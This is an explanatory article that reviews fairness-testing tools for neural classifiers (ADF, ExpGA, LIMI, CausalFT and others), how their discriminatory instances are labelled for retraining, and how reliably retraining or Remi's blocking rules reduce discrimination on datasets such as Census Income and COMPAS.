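All of this assumes that the better-treated group lost something it should have had. A defender of retraining could reply that the original predictions were mistakes. If the network was overlooking dangerous men because of their age and ethnicity, rating more of them as high risk would correct the mistake, and the public might benefit. Chen and colleagues report that in 60.9% of the combinations, the repair also raised the rate at which members of the unprivileged group received favourable predictions they did not qualify for. A lender might call some of these gains errors, and a borrower who cannot repay may not benefit from the loan.

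The reply is sound in principle, but the TestSGD experiment gives it little support. The original network labelled the added examples, so any corrections would be accidental. On Census Income, the retrained network also seems to predict too few high incomes. Just under a quarter of the people in the dataset earn more than $50,000, but the network now predicts this for 18.9% of the men in the group and 8.8% of everyone else. Men aged 40 to 79 are unlikely to earn less than average, so predicting high incomes for fewer of them probably made the network less realistic about them.

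A tester would need to compare predictions with outcomes separately inside and outside the group to settle the question, but Zhang and Wang report accuracy only for the whole dataset. Even a separate comparison would be limited for COMPAS, because the network learned to predict another tool's risk score, not whether people reoffended.

### Why stable accuracy says little

Overall accuracy changed by a point or less on five of the eight networks, which sounds reassuring. But a small group has little influence on an overall average. If a group makes up a share s of the data and retraining changes a fraction c of its predictions, those changes can move overall accuracy by at most

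s × c.

If a group makes up 5% of the data, changing 60% of its predictions changes overall accuracy by at most 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

Suppose a file describes 7,000 defendants, of whom 350 belong to the group. The network predicts correctly for 280 of the 350, or 80%. Retraining then makes 210 of those predictions wrong, leaving 70 correct, or 20%. If the network made 5,530 correct predictions across all defendants before retraining, it now makes 5,320, and its overall accuracy has fallen only from 79% to 76%.

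The real COMPAS network lost 0.5 points of accuracy, which is 35 people in a file of that size. A rise from 20.7% to 80.9% means about 211 more high-risk labels in a group of 350. If these were the only changes, about 123 would be new mistakes and 88 would be corrections. But retraining also changed predictions for other defendants, so the true split could be quite different and can't be calculated from the overall figure.

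On German Credit, the network's accuracy was 100% both before and after retraining, which almost certainly means that Zhang and Wang measured it on records the network had trained on. If both versions labelled all of those records correctly, retraining changed none of the decisions about those real borrowers. The 26-point fall for women in their sixties must then have occurred among the slightly altered copies that TestSGD generates, and it may show little more than how the network behaves between the points it has memorised.

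### What the experiment leaves open

Zhang and Wang repaired the highest-scoring rule set on each network, then retested only that rule set. They did not repeat the search, so a different group could have had a larger gap than the one they reported. They also chose how much data to add using the same score they reported. A fairer procedure would choose the amount using one set of records and measure the result on another.

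The retest has another weakness. TestSGD makes its test inputs the same way it makes its new training examples, so the retrained network may have been trained on near-copies of the test inputs. It could do well on these without treating new applicants from the same group any differently. Chen and colleagues used a stronger design. They kept 30% of the records for testing and repeated each experiment 20 times with a new random split, whereas Zhang and Wang averaged three runs and did not report how much the runs differed.

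The experiments also lack a control for training time. Training a network for longer can change its predictions even without new data, and accuracy rose by 4.2 points on Crime and 1.6 points on the Wikipedia comments, more than would normally be expected from a fairness repair. Retraining a second copy of each network for the same time on only the original data would show how much of the change came from the added examples.

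## How do tests on individual cases supply retraining data, and who labels it?

TestSGD's examples can even out the rates of two groups without correcting any single decision. Tests for individual discrimination examine single decisions to find discriminatory instances, which an engineer can add to the training data with labels that no longer depend on the protected attribute. The engineer needs a tool that finds enough of these inputs and a way to decide their labels.

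### From random sampling to guided search

Themis, the 2017 tool, draws its inputs at random, so it can estimate how common discriminatory instances are, but it collects them slowly because they are often rare. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, picked 1,000 seeds at random from Census Income and found that changing the sex altered the network's label for only 0.7% of them.

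Aequitas, from 2018, divides the search into two phases, and most later tools copy this design. The global phase samples random inputs until it has found some discriminatory instances. The local phase then makes small changes to their unprotected features. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, this relies on the fact that trained networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly, so the neighbours of a discriminatory instance are often discriminatory too. Aequitas also learns which features are worth changing and changes those more often. But it uses the same probabilities of choosing each feature for every input, even though savings may be decisive for one applicant and irrelevant for another.

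In *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018) borrowed symbolic execution from the testing of ordinary programs. Each route through a program's "if" statements corresponds to a list of conditions on the input. A tester reverses one condition, and a solver finds an input that satisfies the new list, which sends the program down a different route.

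A neural network has no readable series of conditions leading to its decision, so their tool, which later papers call SG, approximates one with a small decision tree. It makes variants of an input, collects the network's labels for them, and fits the tree to the results. One branch might read "if savings are under 5,000 and employment is under two years, refuse". Reversing the second condition produces an applicant with low savings and a longer employment record. SG first reverses conditions in which the tree has high confidence, to reach new parts of the input space. Once it finds a discriminatory instance, it reverses only low-confidence conditions, to stay near that instance.

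### ADF's two phases

ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) uses the network's gradients instead of a surrogate tree, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per feature, showing how fast and in which direction an output of the network changes as that feature increases. Calculating it takes little computation but requires access to the network's weights.

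The global phase looks for discriminatory instances in many different parts of the data.

1. ADF takes a real record x as a seed. It first sorts the records into clusters and draws from each cluster in turn, so that the seeds vary.
2. It tries the other possible values of the protected attributes. If any of them changes the label, x is a discriminatory instance and the search from this seed stops.
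3. Otherwise, ADF keeps the altered version x′ whose output differs most from that of x.
4. It computes, for both x and x′, the gradient of the network's error relative to the recorded label. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected feature, it moves that feature by one unit in that direction, in both records.
5. It resets any value outside the feature's permitted range to the nearest permitted value (clipping), then returns to step 2. It gives up after ten rounds.

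Step 4 pushes both records towards the opposite label. Suppose the male version of an applicant scores 1.2 and the female version 0.5, so the network approves both. Lowering each score by 0.8 gives 0.4 and −0.3, and the network now approves only the male version. If the two scores were almost equal at the start, both would probably cross zero together, which is why step 3 picks the version with the most different output.

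The local phase starts from each pair that the global phase has found and tries to keep the two labels different. It therefore prefers features that have little effect on either record. With g and g′ for the gradients of the two records, the probability of choosing unprotected feature a is

p(a) = [1 / (|g(a)| + |g′(a)|)] / Σ [1 / (|g(b)| + |g′(b)|)],

where the sum runs over all unprotected features b. ADF moves the chosen feature up or down by one unit at random, clips it, and checks the pair again.

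Zhang and colleagues follow one Census Income record through ADF's global and local phases. The seed is a man who works 40 hours a week, and changing his sex does not alter the label. One global step changes five features and raises his hours to 41, after which changing his sex does alter the label. In the local phase, hours per week has a 61% chance of being the next feature to change. ADF lowers it back to 40, which produces a second discriminatory instance.

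On this dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the global phase succeeded for 334 of 1,000 seeds. With up to 1,000 local attempts for each success, ADF collected 47,644 discriminatory instances, or about 140 per successful seed. Many of these instances are very similar to one another, and their count measures how productive the search is, not how often the network discriminates. ADF needed 79 seconds to find 1,000 instances, while SG needed 2,128.

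EIDIG speeds up the same design. In the global phase, it adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous direction so that the search is less likely to get stuck. In the local phase, it reuses old gradients instead of recomputing them at every step.

### Search without the weights

*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExpGA, which needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to its labels. An organisation can therefore use it to test a model it has bought, even if it cannot inspect the weights. ExpGA uses a standard explanation method to rank the features by their influence on each decision, and selects as seeds the records in which a protected attribute ranks high. A genetic algorithm then takes these seeds as its starting population, favours records whose predicted probability changes most when the protected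 attribute changes, swaps blocks of features between them, and occasionally alters a feature at random.

LIMI, from Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, searches for realistic inputs. It uses a generative model, a second network that has learned to turn lists of random numbers, called latent vectors, into records that resemble the training data. LIMI generates a million records, has the tested network label them, and fits a flat boundary between the latent vectors that lead to one label and those that lead to the other. If w is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and b fixes the boundary's position, LIMI moves a vector z onto the boundary in one step:

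z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.

The real boundary is not flat, so LIMI also tries the points 0.3 units to either side. It turns the three vectors into records and changes the protected attribute in each until it finds a discriminatory instance.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) introduced CausalFT, which works on top of an existing search tool. CausalFT uses the training data to estimate a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which others. It then picks the unprotected feature that the protected attribute affects most. For age in Census Income, this might be marital status. During the search, the two records in a pair may differ in both age and marital status, and the tool changes only the other features. This prevents the search from focusing mainly on features that have little to do with age.

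A pair that differs in marital status doesn't show discrimination by age alone, so CausalFT then searches the real test records for one that matches a generated record in everything except age and receives a different label. Du and Chen report improvements, many of them modest, in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons across datasets, models, tools and measures. In one network trained on Census Income, with sex as the protected attribute, the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory instances rose from 27.2% to 28.4% with ADF and from 22.6% to 24.8% with SG.

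### Which answer is right?

Two loan applicants might each earn 2,400 a month, have 3,000 in savings and ask for 10,000, and differ only in sex. If the network approves the man and refuses the woman, the pair shows that sex changed the decision, but not whether the network should have approved both or refused both.

When a bank's network approves a man and refuses a matching woman, a test can leave open which decision was right, but retraining can't, because every training example needs a label. If the engineer adds the pair with the network's own labels, the network learns to keep discriminating. Labeling both records "approve" improves the woman's chances, while labeling both "refuse" reduces the man's. The bank usually can't choose the label by checking whether the loans were repaid, because the search for discriminatory pairs invented at least one of the applicants.

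The rule for choosing new labels determines what the network learns, but papers on these tools often treat it as a detail. Fan and colleagues, for example, write that earlier methods retrain after "modifying the labels" of the instances they find, but don't explain how the new labels are chosen.

#### A vote of several models

Ma, Tian and colleagues have four models vote on the label of each generated instance: a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a small neural network. They say this follows ADF and EIDIG. The vote is useful if the tested network's decision boundary has a kink that the other models don't share. The others may then give both applicants the same label, and retraining smooths out the kink.

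The usual argument for voting assumes that voters are right more often than not and make mistakes independently. If three such models are each right in 70% of cases, their majority is right in 78.4%. But suppose past loan officers treated women harshly, and models trained on those decisions each label only 40% of the women in some group correctly. The majority then labels 35.2% of them correctly, fewer than any single model does. Models trained on the same records also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them adds little information.

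In the loan example, all four models may have learned to approve the man and refuse the woman. If they vote on the two records separately, they give the same labels as the tested network, and the new training data repeat the bias. The engineer can avoid this by having the models vote on only one record and giving both records the winning label. But then both applications would be approved if the models voted on the man's record and refused if they voted on the woman's.

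#### The seed's recorded label

An engineer could instead give both records the label of the real case that the search started from. The two labels then agree, so the pair teaches the network to ignore sex for that profile. Whether the network learns to approve or refuse depends on that case's label. If the search started from a woman whom the bank refused, for example, both records are labeled as refusals.

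Passing on the seed's label works best when the generated record is still close to the seed. That is doubtful after ADF's global phase, which moves a record in the direction that makes its recorded label less likely. After ten rounds that each lower savings and shorten employment, an applicant the bank once approved may no longer be a good risk. Themis and LIMI have no seed label to pass on, since they build their inputs from random values.

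#### Flipping the attribute and keeping the label

The third approach needs no search. The engineer copies every real record, changes the protected attribute in the copy, keeps the recorded label, and trains on both versions. The following invented figures describe applicants who are identical in all unprotected features.

| Loans approved | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past records | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
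| With flipped copies added | 80 of 150 (53%) | 80 of 150 (53%) |

If a network trained on the past records learned the more common label for each sex, it would approve the men and refuse the women. Adding the flipped copies to the training data makes the approval rates equal, and the network would then approve everyone. Each copy keeps the original's unprotected features, so its label still comes from a case with exactly those finances.

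However, the outcome depends on the sizes of the groups. If the bank had approved 30 of 50 men and 40 of 100 women, the rate for each sex would be the same as before, but the combined rate would be 70 of 150, or 47%. The retrained network would then refuse everyone, which would hurt the men without helping the women. Flipping averages past decisions without correcting them, so harsh treatment of a large group lowers the combined rate used to decide every application.

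Attributes with more than two values need more copies. Race has five values in Census Income, so the engineer must add four copies of each record to equalise the rates exactly. Adding only one copy, with a randomly chosen race, would weaken the connection between race and the label but not remove it. Varying several attributes at once multiplies the number of versions, and copies would soon make up most of the training file.

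Ma, Tian and colleagues use flipping to find seeds. They change the protected attribute in every record, keep the labels, and train a second model on the altered file alone. In the first loan example, this model would learn a 60% approval rate for women and 40% for men, the reverse of the original rates. Records on which the two models disagree are promising places to look for discrimination. On Census Income, 35.5% of the seeds they chose this way were discriminatory instances with respect to sex. To repair a model, the training data has to include the original records as well as the altered ones, so that the two opposite patterns cancel out.

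A lender could also approve both applicants in every pair. This protects the worse-treated applicant from levelling down, but it is a policy about who should bear the risk of a mistake. The test results provide no evidence that the applicants would repay.

### Inputs that could not exist

Census Income has a feature for family relationship, with values that include "husband" and "wife". If a tool changes only the sex in a husband's record, it creates a female husband, a combination almost absent from the 1994 data. The network has therefore had few such examples to learn from. If the predicted label changes, the tester can't tell whether the network treats women worse or just behaves erratically on unfamiliar input. There is also no obvious correct label to use in retraining.

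The search can also produce unrealistic cases. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a loan to a ten-year-old, which earlier tools might generate. They compared LIMI with six existing tools, and the table shows results for LIMI and five of them on a Census Income network, with sex as the protected attribute. Each tool had up to an hour. The similarity score averages how closely individual features, and the relationships between pairs of features, match the real data. They measured it on samples collected without the time limit.

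| Tool | What guides the search | Needs the weights | Discriminatory instances found | Similarity to real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aequitas | Which features worked before | No | 3,484 | 50.5% |
| SG | Surrogate decision tree | No | 1,806 | 43.2% |
| ADF | Gradients | Yes | 11,540 | 63.8% |
| EIDIG | Gradients with momentum | Yes | 12,503 | 63.5% |
| ExpGA | Explanations and a genetic algorithm | No | 40,877 | 41.2% |
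| LIMI | Boundary in a generative model | No | 86,065 | 81.0% |

ExpGA finds many instances but has the lowest similarity, probably because swapping blocks of features between people creates strange combinations. LIMI does best on both measures, but its similarity score applies only to the record that the generative model produces. LIMI creates the other record in the pair by changing only the protected attribute, so a realistic record of a male husband can be paired with an unrealistic record of a female husband.

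Xiao and colleagues defend this step by noting that the protected attributes are only weakly correlated with the other features, at 0.09 on average for Census Income. But an average can hide one very strong relationship, such as the one between sex and the family relationship "husband". A correlation based on ranks also means little for features like family relationship, whose code numbers have no natural order.

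Clipping, the simplest safeguard, checks each feature separately, so it cannot detect an impossible combination. It can also introduce errors. In ADF's worked example, the man's country of birth is missing, which is coded as 100. The search lowers the code to 99, and clipping then changes it to 39, the highest valid country code, so the missing value becomes a specific country.

RULER, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, relaxes the definition of a pair by letting the unprotected features differ within a small range while the protected attributes change. This makes pairs easier to find, but if the woman also has slightly lower savings, the savings may explain her refusal. CausalFT allows such differences only during the search. It also restricts every feature to values that occur in the training data, and requires one record in each final pair to be real.

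That last requirement is strict, because Du and Chen's test file for Census Income contains about 13,600 records, while the features allow 4.81 billion combinations. A generated record should therefore rarely have a real counterpart that differs only in age or sex. But Du and Chen say the search for a counterpart seldom fails, which suggests most of their generated records stay very close to real ones.

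A more ambitious method changes everything the protected attribute would have affected. Chen and colleagues give a medical example: age influences the relative size of a patient's organs, so realistically changing the age in a chest scan means changing the organs too. For the husband, the tool would at least change "husband" to "wife". Deciding where to stop is harder. Women in the 1994 data earned less on average, so a fully adjusted female version might have a lower income, and the network could then refuse her for that reason. Someone who thinks the pay gap is itself unfair would want to keep the income the same. The causal graph can show that sex affects income, but whether a lender may take the difference into account is a moral and legal question.

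Filters can also exclude real people. Du and Chen set no limits on how the protected attribute may combine with other features, because such limits can themselves discriminate. Their example is very talented students who graduate from university unusually young. A filter that rejected young graduates as unrealistic would leave them out of both the test and the repair. A gentler solution for the husband is to merge "husband" and "wife" into "spouse" before training. Changing the sex then no longer contradicts the family relationship, and the network has one less way to infer the applicant's sex.

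## How much discrimination does retraining on individual cases remove?

Studies published up to 2023 mostly reported that retraining on discriminatory instances worked well, often removing around half of the measured discrimination. A 2026 study of twenty networks found much less consistent results. Some retrained networks had more discriminatory instances than before, and some gave everyone the same prediction.

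### The early results

Zhang and colleagues, who built ADF, tested whether the discriminatory instances it finds can help repair the network. They picked 5% of the instances at random, added them to the original data and retrained the network. They then drew a large random sample of inputs and measured what share were discriminatory instances. They averaged the results over five runs and did the same with instances from two older tools, Aequitas and SG.

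| Dataset and protected attribute | Before | After, Aequitas | After, SG | After, ADF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Income, age | 10.88% | 4.03% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
| Census Income, race | 9.75% | 7.05% | 6.89% | 6.15% |
| Census Income, sex | 3.14% | 2.33% | 1.90% | 1.65% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 4.60% | 1.68% | 2.04% | 1.19% |
| German Credit, age | 27.93% | 13.91% | 13.19% | 12.05% |
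| German Credit, sex | 7.68% | 4.58% | 4.66% | 3.93% |

Retraining on ADF's instances reduced the discrimination rate by 57.2% on average, compared with 49.1% for SG's and 45.1% for Aequitas's. With ADF's instances, the rate on Census Income fell by 79% for age but only 37% for race, and about one random input in 16 still got a different label when the race changed.

The 5% is a share of the instances found, so the number added can be very large relative to the training file. ADF's main search found 256,980 instances for age on Census Income, and 5% of those is about 12,800, compared with 32,561 original records. For age on German Credit, 5% is about 11,700, nearly twenty times the 600 original records. If Zhang and colleagues drew on these searches, their repaired German Credit network learned mostly from generated records.

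The tools are also hard to compare because they supplied different numbers of retraining examples. Aequitas found only 6,045 instances for age on Census Income, so the 5% used for retraining came to about 300. Those 300 would account for a fall in discrimination from 10.88% to 4.03%, while retraining with ADF's 12,800 lowered it to 2.26%. Most of the benefit apparently came from a few hundred examples, and ADF's lead may be due as much to the number of examples as to their quality. Zhang and colleagues do not report the retrained networks' accuracy, so it is unclear whether retraining reduced it.

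They also retrained networks that flag toxic comments, using two datasets and four kinds of identity word: country, ethnicity, race and religion. They could not measure the rate of discrimination among random inputs, because random words don't make a readable comment. Instead, they ran ADF on comments kept out of training, collected about 156,000 discriminatory instances for each network and attribute, and checked how many the retrained network treated consistently. The average was 60.2%, with a range from 40.4% to 72.4%.

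Certified training, tested for comparison, does not need a list of discriminatory instances. For each comment, it calculates a limit on how much any permitted word swap could change the network's output, and adjusts the weights to keep that limit small. It repaired 61.0% of the instances on average, almost the same as retraining. But of two network designs that read a text word by word, retraining did better on the one called LSTM, in six of eight comparisons, and certified training did better on the one called GRU, in seven of eight.

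Another comparison suggests that searching for pairs matters less for repair than for testing. Zhang and colleagues also retrained two of the networks on instances from an ordinary adversarial attack, which pushes one comment towards the opposite label and ignores its counterpart. This repaired 63.4% of the test instances on one network and 57.1% on the other, compared with 64.2% and 56.6% after retraining on ADF's instances.

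The paper on EIDIG, the faster version of ADF, reported a larger average reduction of 80.03%. Ma, Tian and colleagues found that the choice of seeds also matters. When they retrained models on instances generated from their more varied seeds, 29% fewer discriminatory instances remained than with the best earlier method.

### Three ways to measure success

The highest figure comes from ExpGA, which generates discriminatory instances with a genetic algorithm. On tabular data, Fan and colleagues retrained the network with added instances equal to 10% of the original dataset. They then rechecked 1,000 instances that ExpGA had found in the original network, and about 97% were no longer discriminatory.

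The figures of 97% and 57.2% measure different things, so the higher one is not necessarily the better result. After retraining, a tester can recheck the discriminatory instances found earlier, measure the rate of discrimination among random inputs, or run the search again on the retrained network. Fan and colleagues rechecked the earlier instances and also repeated the search, and their results show how much the two measurements can differ.

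| Dataset and protected attribute | Old instances still discriminatory | Success rate of the search, before | Success rate of the search, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census Income, sex | 0.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| Census Income, age | 3.9% | 67.8% | 19.9% |
| Census Income, race | 1.7% | 33.4% | 22.5% |
| German Credit, sex | 2.3% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| German Credit, age | 7.8% | 73.4% | 53.6% |
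| Bank Marketing, age | 8.4% | 57.9% | 41.7% |

On Bank Marketing, retraining fixed more than nine in ten of the discriminatory instances found earlier, but ExpGA still succeeded in two in five attempts to find new ones. Its success rate fell by an average of 43% across these six settings, or 56% when four settings with film reviews are included. For one set of reviews, with country as the protected attribute, about three hours of searching produced only 18 instances. On the tabular data, accuracy on ordinary records fell by at most 1.4 points.

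Rechecking old instances makes retraining look most effective, because the network may have trained on near-copies of the test cases, as in TestSGD's retest. Running the search again is a stricter test because the tool can look for new weak spots. But the search's success rate depends on the tool and how long it runs, and is a poor measure of how many applicants a bank would treat unfairly. A repair that makes one tool's search harder may leave weak spots that another tool can find.

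Random inputs avoid the bias of the search, but most of them describe unlikely people. Xiao and colleagues therefore also measured the rate among real records when they tested LIMI, which generates more realistic instances. Before retraining, 7.13% of random inputs and 16.31% of real records were discriminatory instances for race on a Census Income network. After retraining on LIMI's instances, the rates were 2.51% and 8.63%. The random sample underestimated the initial rate among real records by more than half and overstated the proportion of discrimination that retraining removed.

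A network that refuses every applicant would pass all three tests. Changing an applicant's sex would never change its answer, so no old instance would remain discriminatory, the rate of discrimination among random inputs would be zero, and a new search would find nothing. A tester therefore also has to check that the repaired network still makes useful distinctions between applicants.

### The same instances, very different results

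Xiao and colleagues retrained models after adding instances equal to 30% of the original dataset, and repeated the procedure five times. With instances generated by LIMI, the rate of discrimination fell by an average of 45.67% among random inputs and 32.81% among real records. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average.

Retraining on LIMI's instances also reduced two measures of unfairness between groups. Statistical parity difference, the gap between groups in how often people get the favourable label, fell by 9.86%. Average odds difference, which measures that gap separately for people who qualify for the label and people who don't and then averages the two, fell by 28.38%. The original gaps were small, so in absolute terms these are improvements of about 0.02 and 0.03.

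German Credit was the exception, as the parity difference stayed at 0.07 for sex and 0.00 for age. Xiao and colleagues conclude that retraining on new discriminatory instances does not make a network fairer on this dataset, which they attribute to the network having memorized the 600 records almost perfectly. Their conclusion is too broad, because age had no parity gap to begin with and individual discrimination did fall. Among random inputs, the rate of individual discrimination by age fell from 41.96% to 29.57%.

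Retraining on other tools' instances sometimes widened the gap between groups. On the Bank Marketing dataset, retraining on ExpGA's instances lowered the discrimination rate among random inputs from 25.79% to 24.38% but raised the parity difference from 0.23 to 0.28.

Xiao and colleagues also retrained networks on ADF's instances, which allows a rare comparison with Zhang and colleagues' results. For age on Census Income, both teams used a six-layer network with an accuracy of about 88.2%, and both measured the rate of discrimination among random inputs. The starting rates were almost identical, at 10.88% and 10.72%. Both teams added between 10,000 and 15,000 instances, if Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the main search. The rate fell to 2.26% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but only to 8.95% in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

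One laboratory reduced discrimination by 79% and the other by 17%, with what seems to be the same repair. The way they measured success can't explain the gap, so the cause probably lies in the retraining itself. Neither article explains how the team labelled the added instances, and the two teams may also have trained for different lengths of time.

Retraining on ExpGA's instances removed even less discrimination when other researchers tested it. The rate fell from 10.72% to 10.30% for age and from 7.13% to 6.94% for race. In this case, the methods of measurement do differ, since Fan and colleagues never used a random sample.

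### Twenty networks in 2026

Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, tested retraining on a wider range of networks. They used twelve networks that other people had built for Census Income and eight for Bank Marketing, with three to eleven layers. Three tools, Themis (which draws inputs at random), ExpGA and LIMI, each searched for discriminatory instances for an hour per network. Akash and colleagues then retrained the networks on the instances each tool found and counted the discriminatory instances again. The table shows the results for the twelve Census Income networks, with averages calculated from the changes they report for each network.

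| Source of the instances | Networks with fewer instances afterwards | Networks with more | Average change | Networks with an F1 score of zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Themis | 5 | 7 | +8% | 1 |
| ExpGA | 9 | 3 | −21% | 1 |
| LIMI | 12 | 0 | −56% | 3 |

The change in the count varied by network, from a 63% fall to a 50% rise with ExpGA's instances, and from a 9% fall to an 85% fall with LIMI's. On Bank Marketing, where Akash and colleagues retrained only on Themis's instances, the count rose for all eight networks, by between 2% and 22%.

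#### What an F1 score of zero means

The F1 score measures how well a classifier finds the cases that deserve the positive label. Suppose a file describes 1,000 people, of whom 240 have high incomes. A network predicts a high income for 200 people and is right about 140 of them. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is 140/200, or 70%. Its recall, the share of high earners it finds, is 140/240, or 58%. F1 combines the two:

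F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

The network has 60 false positives and 100 false negatives, so its F1 is 280/440, or 0.64. Its accuracy is 84%. These figures are typical of the Census Income networks before retraining.

A network that predicts a low income for everyone is still right about the 760 low earners, so its accuracy is 76%. But it finds no high earners, so it has no true positives and its F1 is zero. The collapsed Census Income networks have an accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.00 because they learned to predict a low income for everyone.

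On Bank Marketing, the collapse is harder to see from accuracy because about 88% of the clients did not open a deposit, so a network that always predicts "no" is about 88% accurate.

| Bank Marketing network | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.48 → 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.54 → 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.58 → 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.89 → 0.15 | 0.58 → 0.21 |
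| 6 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.53 → 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.89 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.89 → 0.81 | 0.43 → 0.09 |

None of the eight networks was much use after retraining. The first three lost at most a percentage point of accuracy, but they could no longer find likely customers. The fifth failed in the opposite direction, and its accuracy of 0.15 and F1 of 0.21 are close to the scores of a network that predicts every client will open a deposit.

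#### What did the study count?

After retraining on LIMI's instances, three networks collapsed to giving everyone the same answer. Such networks should have no discriminatory instances, yet Akash and colleagues count 11,208, 11,209 and 11,208 in them. One of the three also collapsed after retraining on Themis's instances, and its count was again 11,208.

F1 is computed on ordinary records, while the search covers unusual ones, so a network could in principle predict "no" for every real person and still vary on strange inputs. But different networks would then be very unlikely to reach the same total. The number itself is a better clue. The usual cleaned version of Census Income, which leaves out records with missing values, has 45,222 people, of whom 11,208 earn more than $50,000. A network that always predicts "no" is wrong about exactly those 11,208 people.

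The count therefore seems to compare a network's answer with the recorded income, at least for some records, when it should compare the network's two answers with each other. Akash and colleagues define a discriminatory instance correctly and do not comment on the coincidence, so any mistake would be in the program that did the counting. The Themis counts before retraining also fit this explanation. They range from about 7,200 to 8,300, and a network with 85% accuracy makes about 6,800 mistakes on 45,222 people.

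If the explanation is right, many of the "discriminatory instances" are ordinary mistakes, and small changes in the count are weak evidence about discrimination. Five of the seven increases after retraining on Themis's instances are below 10%. A sixth, of 46%, comes from a collapsed network, whose true count should have fallen to zero. Three collapsed networks raise LIMI's average reduction, because they count as reductions of 70% to 85%. Without them, the average is 48%.

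The table is also inconsistent about the accuracy of one of the original networks, which it lists as 0.78 in one comparison and 0.85 in the other two. The collapses in accuracy and F1 are stronger evidence than the counts of discriminatory instances, because the two measures agree and do not depend on how anyone counted those instances.

### Blocking risky cases instead of retraining

Akash and colleagues' own proposal, Remi, leaves the network unchanged. It learns where the network tends to discriminate and sends cases in those regions to a human reviewer. This avoids having to choose a label for each discriminatory pair, because the reviewer decides the case.

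Remi makes a counterpart for each record by changing the protected attribute and any feature that depends on it, so that "husband" becomes "wife". It runs the network on both records and labels the pair fair if the answers match and unfair if they differ. It then trains a decision tree to predict this label, in order to find the kinds of people for whom a change of sex, race or age would change the network's answer, whatever that answer is. Each branch that ends mostly in unfair pairs becomes a blocking rule.

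One test case was a simple set of hand-written rules for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, which treated some young men and women differently. Remi found 206 discriminatory instances among 6,908 people in the COMPAS data, and a single rule covered all of them by selecting people aged 20 or under with at most three prior offences. Sending those people to a reviewer removed every instance and blocked nobody unnecessarily.

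The boundary is less clear in a second program, for hiring. It uses only college rank and years of experience, but ethnicity influences which college an applicant attended. Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Remi reduced the discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2, but in doing so it also blocked 2,670 applicants whom the program had treated consistently. In four of six such programs, the rules removed every discriminatory instance. They did worst on a program with random elements, where 1,338 of 3,286 instances remained and the rules wrongly blocked 1,567 people.

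The rules for the neural networks are much harder to read. A typical Census Income network needed about 450 rules, with an average of 14 to 19 conditions each. These rules covered 41% to 84% of the instances that ExpGA had found. The next table shows how blocking changed the counts.

| Networks and source of the instances | Reduction in counted instances | People wrongly blocked, per network |
| --- | --- | --- |
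| Census Income, Themis | 42–56% | 1,164–1,927 |
| Census Income, ExpGA | 71–85% | 931–1,727 |
| Census Income, LIMI | 83–95% | 1,901–4,723 |
| Bank Marketing, Themis | 61–69% | 361–582 |

On the first Census Income network, with Themis's instances, the rules stopped 3,062 discriminatory decisions and wrongly blocked 1,323 others. A reviewer would have to review all 4,385 cases, three in ten of them needlessly. A rule that sent everyone to a reviewer would achieve a 100% reduction, so reductions from blocking need to be read alongside the number of needless reviews.

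The percentage reductions are larger for ExpGA and LIMI mainly because those tools start with more instances. On the first Census Income network, Themis began with 7,173 instances, ExpGA with 26,647 and LIMI with 38,049, and blocking left 4,111, 4,234 and 4,294. About 3,600 to 4,750 instances remained on every Census Income network, whichever tool supplied them. Akash and colleagues instead attribute the larger reductions to the tree having more instances to learn from.

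Some of those remaining thousands may be ordinary mistakes, if the count includes them. The three networks that LIMI's instances had ruined support this suspicion. They answered "no" to everyone, so blocking rules had no discrimination to prevent. Yet when Akash and colleagues added the rules, the count fell from about 11,200 to between 3,086 and 3,264.

Blocking has the advantage of leaving the network's weights unchanged, so the network can't collapse. It also works on a model that an organisation has bought and cannot retrain. Retraining before blocking added little. With Themis's instances on Census Income, the combination left fewer counted instances than blocking alone on six networks and more on the other six.

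The rules cover only the regions that the search has explored, so Akash and colleagues recommend repeating the audit as the model or the data change. They also warn that they may not know every way one feature depends on another, so some of the counterparts may describe people who could not exist. They did not test the reviewers, who could also treat men and women differently.

### Why do the results disagree?

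Akash and colleagues suggest that retraining can fail when the added instances lie too far from the real data, and some of the evidence supports this. Of the tools that Xiao and colleagues compared, LIMI produces the most realistic instances, and its instances reduced discrimination most consistently in both studies. Themis's random inputs did worst. But ExpGA's instances lowered the count on nine of twelve networks, despite having the lowest realism score for sex on Census Income. LIMI's instances also led to the most collapses on Census Income. Realistic inputs probably help, but they are not enough to make retraining safe.

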